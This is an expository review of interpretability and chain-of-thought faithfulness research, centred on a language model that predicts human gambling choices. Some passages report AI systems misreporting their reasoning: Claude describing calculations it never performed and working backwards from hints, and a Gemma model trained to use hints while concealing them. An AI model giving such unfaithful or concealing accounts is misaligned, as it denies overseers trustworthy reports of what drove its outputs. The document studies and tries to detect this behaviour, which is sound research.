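Two networks can make the same predictions and explain them in the same way while computing them differently, so some researchers examine the internal computations. A network like Qwen passes text through a few dozen layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the later layers use. If the certainty effect is more than a phrase in the model's text, something in the activations should correspond to it.

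Before concluding that the label "certainty effect" matches a mechanism in the network, a researcher would want evidence that a program can read from the activations that an option is certain, that changing those activations changes the prediction, and that the same activations occur when the text mentions certainty.

Researchers usually look for a concept as a direction, a list of numbers v that is as long as the list of activations h. With v scaled to length 1, they can do three things with it:

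reading: s = h · v

adding: h′ = h + c × v

removing: h′ = h − (h · v) × v

The product h · v multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the reading is 3. Adding the direction v to h with a strength c of 2 gives (5, 4), and removing the direction from h gives (0, 4). Adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs is called steering. Probes like Goodfire's also read from activations.

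Each kind of evidence is weak on its own. Certainty may be readable from the network's activity just because the prompt contains the words "for sure", even if no later layer uses that information. Steering may change the prediction by a route the network doesn't normally take, for example by making large numbers more likely. Some activity is almost guaranteed when the text mentions certainty, because the network has to process the words it has just written. Only a direction that passes all three tests would show that the label matches a mechanism.

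### Directions for risk preference

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) studied Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, and derived directions from its own behaviour. Zhu and Griffiths also worked on the gambling study.

They first measured which gambles the model preferred. Every gamble paid $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied. The model chose between two gambles. The researchers kept the one it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this for 3,000 choices. If π(z) is the strength of the model's preference for gamble z, the method assumes that the model switches from z to a new gamble z′ with probability

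π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′))

So a gamble with three times the strength of its rival wins three quarters of the time. Over a long run, gambles like it also appear in the sequence about three times as often as gambles like its rival, so the researchers can estimate π by counting how often each kind appears. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of sampling from an unknown distribution.

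Next, they showed the model one gamble at a time, told it to answer in one word how much the gamble appealed to it, and recorded the activations. They then fitted a regression to predict π from these activations, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero, and used the resulting list of weights as the direction. They computed a second direction in the same way from the model's answers when asked the most it would pay to play each gamble. For comparison, they computed a third from words alone, using the difference in activations between words such as "danger" and words such as "safety".

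The researchers tested the directions on four choices, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 against a sure $3,000, or a 5% chance of losing $100 against a sure loss of $5. Adding the choice-based or the price-based direction made the model more likely to gamble, and subtracting either one made it less likely. The researchers plot the sizes of these shifts but don't give the numbers. The direction built from words had little effect. Steering worked best at layer 39, close to the output, but they picked this layer using the same four choices, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it would on new ones.

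The directions also changed the model's risk ratings for 150 activities and what it wrote about them. With the choice-based direction added, it wrote that stealing a cable TV connection was "a slightly more minor offense" than some other types of theft.

If the choice-based and price-based directions both captured one risk preference, they should resemble each other. They did at layer 41, where their correlation was 0.64. The correlation was lower in earlier layers, at 0.48 in layer 25, 0.04 in layer 10 and −0.63 in layer 1, where the directions were closer to opposite. The early layers probably contain mostly information about the words and digits in the prompt, and a regression can find weights there that fit either measure even if no risk preference is present. Some disagreement is also normal with this kind of regression, because it selects somewhat arbitrarily among activations that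 contain the same information.

It is also unclear how much the directions have to do with risk. Anyone would prefer an 80% chance of $100 to a 20% chance, whatever their attitude to risk, so π must partly reflect expected value. Comparing only gambles with the same expected value, such as a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing, would isolate the attitude to risk.

The gamble is option A in the sample prompt. If it was option A in every prompt, a direction added so close to the output might also have worked simply by making the letter A more likely. Swapping the options would settle this. Making A more likely would not explain the changes in the ratings and the text as easily, so I expect at least part of the effect to involve meaning.

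The smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct chose the gamble every time, and none of the directions changed that. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths attribute this to a ceiling effect, which explains why adding a direction had no effect, but not why subtracting it had none either.

### Directions for words and directions for choices

The direction built from words may have failed for a general reason. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) built directions from several sources and measured what each one changed in four models, including Qwen2.5-7B. They measured behaviour with two games in which a player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon, earning more each time but risking a loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risky activities. They counted an effect only if it was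 more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

| Source of the direction | Median effect on choices | Median effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risky activities) |

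Directions from descriptions changed what the models said about themselves but not what they chose, and directions from choices did the reverse. Only directions from instructions affected both, and much of their effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as "as many cards as possible". After the researchers removed twelve such cues from these directions, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

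The two kinds of direction were also nearly at right angles, so adding one hardly changed the measurement along the other. Kocielnik and colleagues could make a model report more risk-taking while it took less risk, or the reverse, by combining the directions with opposite signs. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

These results suggest that a direction built from sentences labelled "risk aversion" in the gambling model's text might change how much the model writes about risk without changing its predictions. But the models in this study answered questionnaires and played games in separate prompts. The gambling model writes its reasons first and predicts from a context that contains them, so changing what it writes could be more likely to change what it predicts.

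Even a direction that changes choices can be specific to one task. The directions from choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so they may represent something like "turn over more cards" rather than risk-taking in general. Similarly, *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that the internal features that best predicted loss chasing on a slot machine did worse than a random baseline on another gambling task.

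### A distinction that is readable but apparently unused

People tend to take more risk after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they still hold, and less after a realised loss, such as selling those shares at the lower price. Psychologists call this the realisation effect. Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for it in language models in *Representation Without Control*.

Researchers wrote pairs of prompts for Gemma 3 4B that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already settled. They computed a direction at layer 18 by subtracting the average activations for open outcomes from the average for settled ones. In 91% of 756 new pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction, as expected. For prompts that called for a bet or an investment, the figure was 81%.

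The distinction was readable, but within pairs, a larger difference in the reading did not go with a larger difference in the bet (correlation 0.07). The researchers then steered the model while it chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.

| Strength and sign of steering | Average change in bet (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (towards open) | +11.80 | 0 |
| +50 (towards settled) | +7.24 | 0 |
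| +75 | +8.21 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | 0 |

Pushing either way along the direction raised the average bet slightly, and at least half of the bets barely moved or did not move consistently. If the direction controlled the bets, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects. The steering was probably not too weak, because the push of 150 was about as large as the natural difference of 137 along the direction between open and settled versions of the betting prompts, assuming both figures use the same scale.

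Still, Walsh and Barkett tried only one model and one layer, and changed only the last token of the prompt. Changing another layer or all the tokens together might have had an effect. It is also doubtful how well Gemma could make the distinction. Asked whether an outcome was settled, it answered correctly 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, although a repeated instruction in some prompts makes this check less reliable. The direction may have picked up differences in wording.

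A concept can also seem absent because a researcher looks for it in the wrong place. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a study of AI in financial research, tracked 24 internal features related to risk. In short documents, these features were about 60 times as active on a fact about risk as on neutral text. At the point where the model made its decision, the features' activity looked the same whether or not the document contained the fact, even at document lengths where the fact affected the model's behaviour. The information must have reached the decision in some form that these features did not capture.

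### Tracing a computation step by step

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) went further in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tracing how one internal concept leads to the next in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They trained a more readable copy of part of the network, made up of 30 million features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. Because the graph describes the copy, they then tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

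For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas becoming active before it answered. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, although it had not written the word.

In other cases, the written steps differed from the traced ones. Anthropic's research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. It probably learned that explanation from human texts, but it had to develop its own way of adding.

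That explanation came after the answer, but Anthropic also traced some reasoning that Claude wrote before answering. For a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the researchers found features for the square root of 64, which matched the written steps. For the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to it.

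The gambling model's text may contain both kinds of step. A product like 0.1 × $92 is easy to compute, and the model can use the written result. But no written calculation leads from "many people will want the guaranteed $27" to a prediction of 71%, so a reader has to trust that the remark affected the number, much as with the cosine.

These methods cannot yet answer this question for a whole chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small part of the computation, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. Understanding a prompt of a few dozen words took people hours, and the gambling model writes hundreds of tokens per problem.

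### Looking for what training added

A researcher could look only for what training changed instead of explaining the whole computation. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used the gambling study's reinforcement learning method to train Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, and its written reasoning never mentioned a hint.

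They then used a readable copy of the network like Anthropic's, but trained on the original model. Where the copy failed to reproduce the new activations, the later training had presumably added something. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that had never been active in the original model were active on every prompt they tested.

This showed where a change had occurred, but not what it was. Training had also altered the format of the answers, and about a tenth of the total change was specific to hints. The pattern was nearly the same for correct and incorrect hints, with a correlation of 0.97. Singhal and Kumar interpret this similarity as a general mechanism for concealment, but a change of format would also look the same for both kinds of hint.

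Comparing Qwen with its trained version in the same way would have this problem, because training changed both the predictions and the writing. It might help to compare the version trained on human choices with those trained on synthetic choices, since changes that appear in all of them are less likely to be related to any particular bias.

### Detecting unfaithful text from activations

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, train a simple classifier to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, without identifying the mechanism. They translate the activations at each layer into words the model is likely to produce. They then compare faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question to find words that distinguish them, such as "provided" and "assess". The classifier relies on tracking these words through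 the layers and from the start to the end of each text.

They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts. Guessing would score 50%. Across five datasets, their method averaged about 75% with Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best competing method reached 66% and 64%. Two small language models that only read the texts scored about 58% and 50%. On biomedical questions, the new method scored only 64% and 62%.

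However, most of the activations came from a model reading text that another model had written. The researchers ran existing texts by up to ten models through Qwen3 or Llama and recorded the activations. The reading model's activations depend only on the question and the text, so the method can't detect anything about the writing model's computation that left no trace in the text. For the gambling model, researchers could record the activations while it writes, but to train the classifier they would also need examples known to be faithful or unfaithful.

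Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, followed a single concept through a model's own reasoning. They computed a direction for safety in Qwen3-4B from pairs of harmful and harmless requests for music playlists. For each written step s, they averaged the activations over its tokens to get hₛ, and measured how closely this average lined up with the direction:

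αₛ = cos(hₛ, v)

The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers then inserted a flawed step halfway through the reasoning. αₛ shifted for several steps where such errors tended to change the model's answer, but only slightly and briefly where they did not. The same measure, with a direction for certainty instead of safety, would show whether the concept of certainty is active in the thoughts that GPT-4.1 labelled "certainty effect".

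### Problems with the tools

Some tools describe activations directly in English. One such tool, the natural language autoencoder, has two parts, both made from language models. The first turns a set of activations into a short description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pass this test without being true. For example, a description might read, "The text offers a guaranteed $27, and the model is lowering its estimate for the gamble because people like certainty." The first half may be enough to reconstruct the activations, so the second half, which is the part a psychologist cares about, could be false without hurting the score. Similarly, the gambling model's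 explanations could be false without lowering its reward.

The researchers who developed the method recommend checking its descriptions by other means, and did so in some cases. After they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations, it ended a line of poetry with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows the activations affect the output, but they don't think it shows that the activations play the role the description gives them.

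Interventions have a different weakness because they can change the mechanism under study. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps. They changed a digit in one step, for example turning 511 + 30 into 611 + 30, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. At that step it did so only 21.1% of the time, which suggests it hardly used the written number.

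But the network may have detected the error and compensated for it. These networks use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. When Kang and colleagues forced the model to use attention patterns from problems with no altered digits, it followed the altered number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other altered problems, the figure was 14.7%, so freezing the attention alone was not enough to produce the increase. The model apparently relies on the written number in normal use, but not when the number looks wrong.

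Deleting or reversing a labelled thought about a gamble could have the same effect. If the model is given the sentence "few people will care that the $27 is guaranteed", it might base its prediction on the payoffs instead, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that such remarks never matter. An intervention can also make an unimportant part of the network look important. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing such a part activated a dormant pathway and altered the output. Strong steering is especially prone to this error because it can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

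### An experiment on the gambling model

A search found no study that has looked inside the trained gambling model for anything corresponding to the named biases. For the certainty effect, an experiment could start with pairs of problems that differ only in whether one option is certain. Option A would pay $27 for sure in one problem and an even chance of $26 or $28 in the other, while option B would stay the same. The two versions of option A have the same expected value, and the second adds very little risk. The average difference between the model's activations on the two problems, measured just before the prediction, would give a direction for certainty. A direction built from problems should be more likely to affect predictions than one built from psychological vocabulary.

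The researchers would then check the direction on new problems with different wording, such as "guaranteed" or "with probability 1". To check that the direction doesn't track the number of outcomes, they would split a prize in an already uncertain option, which should not change the reading.

Next, they would remove the direction while keeping the written text fixed. If certainty makes the model favour the $27, the predicted share for option B should rise when A is certain and stay the same when both options are uncertain. Removing random directions should not have this effect. Part of the influence may pass through the text, so they would repeat the test while letting the model write new reasons.

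Finally, they would measure αₛ for every thought and compare the thoughts labelled "certainty effect" with others about the same problem, including those that mention certainty only to dismiss it. Removing the direction from only the labelled thoughts would show whether its activity in them affects the prediction.

| Readable | Removal changes the prediction as expected | Active in the labelled thoughts | Likely interpretation |
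|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The label matches a mechanism |
| Yes | No | Yes | The text discusses certainty, but the prediction does not depend on it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The prediction depends on certainty, but the labels don't show where |
| No | – | – | No single direction represents certainty, though the model may still reproduce the effect |

The network quite possibly has no separate part for the certainty effect. In prospect theory, that effect is one end of the probability weighting curve, and the network might have learned something like the whole curve.

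To study loss aversion, researchers could use coin flips that win or lose money. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) used such flips to estimate λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, with and without steering towards fear. Without steering, λ was about 1 for the Qwen3 reasoning models, so they showed little loss aversion in their own choices. In the gambling model, the direction would have to change predictions about other people.

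The models trained on synthetic choices could be used to check the whole procedure. The model trained to maximise expected value still often wrote about risk aversion, which played no part in its data. It might well have a readable direction for risk aversion that is active whenever the text mentions risk aversion, but removing that direction should leave the predictions almost unchanged.

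## Whether a faithful account of the model would explain people

If the experiments inside the network showed that the label "certainty effect" matches a mechanism in the gambling model, and that the model's text describes that mechanism correctly, we would know why the model predicts that 71% of people will take the gamble. We still wouldn't know why those people took it, because they may have decided in a different way that leads to the same percentage.

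### From label counts to human psychology

Zhu and colleagues conclude from the labels that rational accounts of human behaviour deserve more attention, and that new theories built on rational principles may be worth developing. Psychologists who study risky choice have put much of their effort into finding departures from rationality and proposing biases or rules of thumb to explain them, but the model wrote mostly about expected value and risk aversion.

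Whether a faithful account of the model would explain people depends on how we read the most frequent label, "expected value". When the model writes "B's expected value is $4.70 higher", it is doing its own calculation, and the sentence may not mean that people do the same one. Expected value would help predict people's choices even if they recognised the better gamble by some other means. GPT-4.1 gives the same label whether the reason describes the model's calculation or people's, so the count combines how the model forecasts with how it explains human choice.

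People can make the choices that expected value recommends without calculating it. Cokely and Kelley (2009), in *Cognitive abilities and superior decision making under risk*, gave 80 students 40 choices between a sure amount and a gamble. Right after each choice, the students reported the thoughts they remembered having. On average, students chose the option with the higher expected value 72% of the time. But of the 71 students whose reports were informative enough to analyse, only three reported calculating or estimating expected values on nearly every choice. The others mostly mentioned simpler points, such as how large one gain was compared with another. Students who mentioned more of these points chose the option with the higher expected value more often.

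A model that really did calculate expected values would therefore predict these students' choices fairly well but describe the thinking of very few of them. The students may have left some calculations out of their reports, but those who mentioned more points also took longer to choose, which suggests that the reports reflected their thinking to some extent. A theory made of simple steps isn't automatically better, either. Cokely and Kelley also tested the priority heuristic, in which people compare the smallest gains, then the probabilities, then the largest gains, and stop as soon as a difference is big enough. It predicted the majority's choice for 45% of the problems, compared with 83% for expected value.

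In some of the rational theories that Zhu and colleagues recommend, people make the best use of limited mental resources. Such people might well skip the multiplication in an expected-value calculation, so these theories could describe Cokely and Kelley's students. But in that case, frequent expected-value calculations in a model's text are not evidence for the theories.

People and language models can also perform similarly overall while using different strategies. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a game in which they had to work out which of four buttons was biased towards red. Players sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then named one. People succeeded in about 61% of games, and the best language models did about as well. The researchers then calculated how often each player would have succeeded by drawing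 the best possible conclusion from its samples. By this measure, every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to sample, but several were as good or better at drawing conclusions from the results.

### Models that expect people to be rational

Expected value may also be prominent in the text because language models predict that people will follow it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, had five models predict people's choices in the same online experiment that Zhu and colleagues used. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step first, its predictions correlated .94 with always taking the option with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated only .48 with that rule.

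Without written reasoning, the correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the rule was .28. Reasoning made its predictions of people's choices much more rational, but raised their correlation with the actual choices only from .48 to .61. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

None of these models had been trained on the gambling data, and Qwen was not among them. Training on human choices must have changed Qwen's predictions a good deal, since they became much more accurate. But Qwen already wrote about expected value before training, so some of the final count could be left over from its original assumptions about people. The smaller model, Gemma, learned from the same human choices and still seldom wrote about expected value. If the counts measured human psychology, they should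 not depend so much on which model did the writing. (Gemma also predicted poorly, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

Readers may not notice the problem, because people also expect others to be rational. In another experiment, participants saw which of several groups of items someone had chosen and judged how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular item. Their judgements closely matched those of a rational model, and GPT-4o's judgements correlated with theirs at .97. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. A psychologist who finds the gambling model's reasons sensible may therefore also be assuming that people are more rational than they are.

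### Prediction, rationale and explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three claims that researchers often treat as one. The table applies them to the gambling model.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for the gambling model |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts choices | Accuracy on new choices | Fairly accurate predictions on new problems |
| It writes plausible rationales | Readers' judgements | A small group of volunteers preferred its reasoning to the backbone's |
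| It explains choices | A tested link between its account and how people decide | None yet |

A system can meet the first two standards without meeting the third. For example, one program could predict choices from patterns in the data while another wrote a convincing paragraph about each prediction. Wang counts the gambling study as stronger evidence than such a system would provide, because the study's reasons come before the prediction and seem to help with it. That may justify calling the reasons hypotheses about people, but not yet explanations. Finding a representation of losses inside the network wouldn't make them explanations either, because that would be a fact about the model.

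Wang sets four requirements for the strongest claim. One is that researchers specify what the explanation is about. It could be a preference such as sensitivity to losses, a rule such as comparing expected values, the information people look at, the steps they go through, an outside influence such as time pressure, or a difference between groups of people. An account that mentions loss aversion, attention and social norms should not get credit for whichever of them later fits the data.

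Researchers also have to show that a weaker system would fail the same test. Wang's examples include a program that writes reasons after seeing the choice, one that repeats textbook psychology, and one whose developers selected its explanations because judges liked them. The evidence also has to suit the target, since eye movements can test a claim about attention but may be little help in testing one about a preference. Researchers should limit the claim to the task and population they studied. Wang does not propose a passing score, because a good measure for one kind of decision may be irrelevant to another.

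### An audit of "loss aversion"

Wang considers a model that predicts choices between gambles and mentions loss aversion in its reasons. Its accuracy and sensible reasons support the claims that it predicts well and writes good rationales. To support loss aversion as the explanation for the choices, researchers would need gambles that distinguish it from risk aversion and from expected value. Wang recommends such gambles but doesn't give any. Here is one set, in which every outcome has a 50% chance.

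| Pair | Narrow option | Wide option | Expected value | Risk aversion | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Win $4 or $6 | Lose $10 or win $30 | Wide | Narrow | Narrow |
| All gains (mixed pair plus $20) | Win $24 or $26 | Win $10 or $50 | Wide | Narrow | Wide |
| All losses (mixed pair minus $40) | Lose $34 or $36 | Lose $10 or $50 | Wide | Narrow | Wide |

The last three columns give the option that each rule favours. In the mixed pair, the expected values are $5 for the narrow option and $10 for the wide one. Someone who counts losses 2.25 times as much as gains values the wide option at

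0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × 2.25 × $10 = $3.75

and prefers the narrow one. In the other two pairs, no option can both win and lose, so counting losses more heavily doesn't change which option is better.

Suppose a risk-averse person values an option at its expected value minus 30 cents for every dollar that its outcomes lie from that value. In the mixed pair, the narrow option is worth $5 − $0.30 = $4.70 to this person and the wide one $10 − $6 = $4. Shifting every outcome by the same amount doesn't change the spread, so this person always takes the narrow option. The certainty effect can't apply, because no outcome in the table is certain.

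Real people may combine these tendencies. Prospect theory includes loss aversion but also transforms values and probabilities nonlinearly. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, it gives the same three answers as loss aversion alone. Setting λ to 1, so that losses and gains count equally, changes the answer only for the mixed pair.

Researchers could test the reference point separately by giving people $20 and then offering them the mixed pair. The possible final amounts would match those in the all-gains pair, but the wide option would still involve losing $10. People who think only of the final amounts should choose as they do in the all-gains pair, while people who already regard the $20 as theirs should be more likely to choose the narrow option.

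If people's choices followed the loss-aversion column, that would be evidence about people. But researchers would need one more comparison before crediting the model's explanation, because any model trained on a psychology textbook can write "loss aversion" when a choice involves a possible loss. For example, they could show the backbone the trained model's predictions and have it write reasons for them. Other readers would then use each set of reasons to predict how people's choices change from pair to pair. If the backbone's reasons helped just as much, the trained model's reasons would deserve no extra credit.

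### Objections to the stricter standard

Some researchers regard prediction as the main achievement. An accurate model that nobody understands may be more useful than a clear theory that predicts poorly, especially to someone who only needs to know how many people will choose each of two pension plans. Wang accepts this as long as nobody calls the prediction an explanation. The two positions are also closer than they look, because the three pairs of gambles also test whether a model still predicts correctly when the usual clues no longer agree.

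Others count a rationale as an explanation if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. By this standard, a remark about the guaranteed $27 is an explanation if it leads a psychologist to a good experiment. Wang doesn't object to using the word that way. But sometimes an explanation has to be true to be useful. For example, someone who wants more people to take the gamble needs to know whether to make the other option less certain or raise the $92 prize.

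A third objection is that people often give poor accounts of their own choices too, so it may seem unfair to hold a language model to a higher standard. Wang replies that psychologists don't take human reports at face value either.

### What people can report about their choices

A classic study in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. This resembles a model whose prediction depends on the order of the options but whose text never mentions that order.

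Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from general ideas about what usually influences what. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read about a job applicant and judged her. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant, such as whether she had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then reported how each fact had influenced their judgements. Separate observers, who had only a brief description of each fact, predicted its influence.

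| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and true effects (correlation) | Readers' reports and observers' predictions (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers were accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, probably because everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. Each correlation appears to rest on only five facts, so the exact values are uncertain. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's prediction. Language models narrowly met this standard in the work of Mayne and colleagues, where a model's own explanation was only slightly more helpful than another model's.

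There are reasons not to generalise too far from these studies. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they admit that some people may have denied that position affected their choice to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual interpretations of the stocking study mistake what people were supposed to introspect on. A shopper could be right that the last pair seemed softest without knowing that its position had made it seem so.

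The stocking study also can't identify which individuals gave a wrong reason, because it shows a pattern across many people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify them in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at the time, and at most 26% when later reports were included.

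Many people gave reasons even when they were shown a photograph they hadn't picked, an effect Johansson and colleagues call choice blindness. Some of the reasons fit only the wrong photograph, and a few fit only the original choice. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman said they chose the woman in the photograph for her dark hair. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a switch found the reasons equally detailed, emotional and confident in both kinds of trial. Fluent, specific reasons are therefore weak evidence of what led to a choice, for people as well as models.

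However, this doesn't help the gambling model. Like Nisbett and Bellows's observers, it is given a description and has to predict what will influence other people. Observers can be right when common beliefs about people are right. But if people's own reports often repeat such beliefs, a model that learned from human writing may repeat them too.

### When thinking aloud is informative

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson's results depend on how researchers ask. In their theory, people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory. Saying these thoughts aloud, or putting an image into words, should not change how people do a task. But when people are asked for reasons, they may have to infer a cause they never attended to. The shoppers had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had no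 memory of its influence to report.

Someone choosing between the $27 and the gamble might say, "$25 is almost as much, and I could get $92." A researcher who records this during the choice has better evidence than one who asks a week later and hears "I like taking risks." The record will still be incomplete, because people leave out steps that have become automatic and say less when a task is demanding. Ericsson and Simon therefore treat what such a record contains as fairly reliable, but they don't treat a missing step as evidence that the step didn't occur.

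The gambling prompt asks for an explanation of other people's behaviour, which requires inference from the start. A chain of thought written in response therefore differs from thinking aloud, even though it comes before the answer. Ericsson and Simon's argument is also about human short-term memory, so it may not hold for a neural network.

Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on gambles in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*. They had 72 people think aloud before each of 19 choices between gambles. A language model then wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, repeatedly trying to improve on the best one so far. It did this once using only the choices and once using both the choices and the spoken thoughts.

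The thoughts improved the programs' fit to ten choices that the language model had not seen, on average and for 59.7% of the participants. The researchers sorted most of the programs into three classes: those that first transform and combine the amounts and probabilities within each option, those that directly compare the two options' values, and those that apply if-then rules. For 69.4% of participants, the best program with the thoughts belonged to a different class from the best program without them. The most notable shift was from direct comparison to combining within each option, which happened for 57% of the participants whose best program without the thoughts made a direct comparison.

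This is encouraging, because the words came from the people whose choices the programs had to predict, and the researchers tested the programs against further choices. But the 69.4% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the class would change if the language model searched again from the same choices. The search also used the ten choices to pick the best program, so they were not a completely fresh test. Giving the language model another person's spoken thoughts would be a good control. If those helped as much, the benefit would come from general ideas about gambling and not from what each person was thinking.

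The same kind of record could test the conclusion about rational accounts. Researchers could have people think aloud about the gambles in Zhu and colleagues' test set, then label their thoughts and the model's using the same written definitions, which would have to distinguish a calculation made to forecast a choice from a claim about how people choose. If people rarely mentioned expected value even when the model's prediction depended on it, the model's reasoning would be a poor description of how people think, even though it was a good way to forecast their choices.
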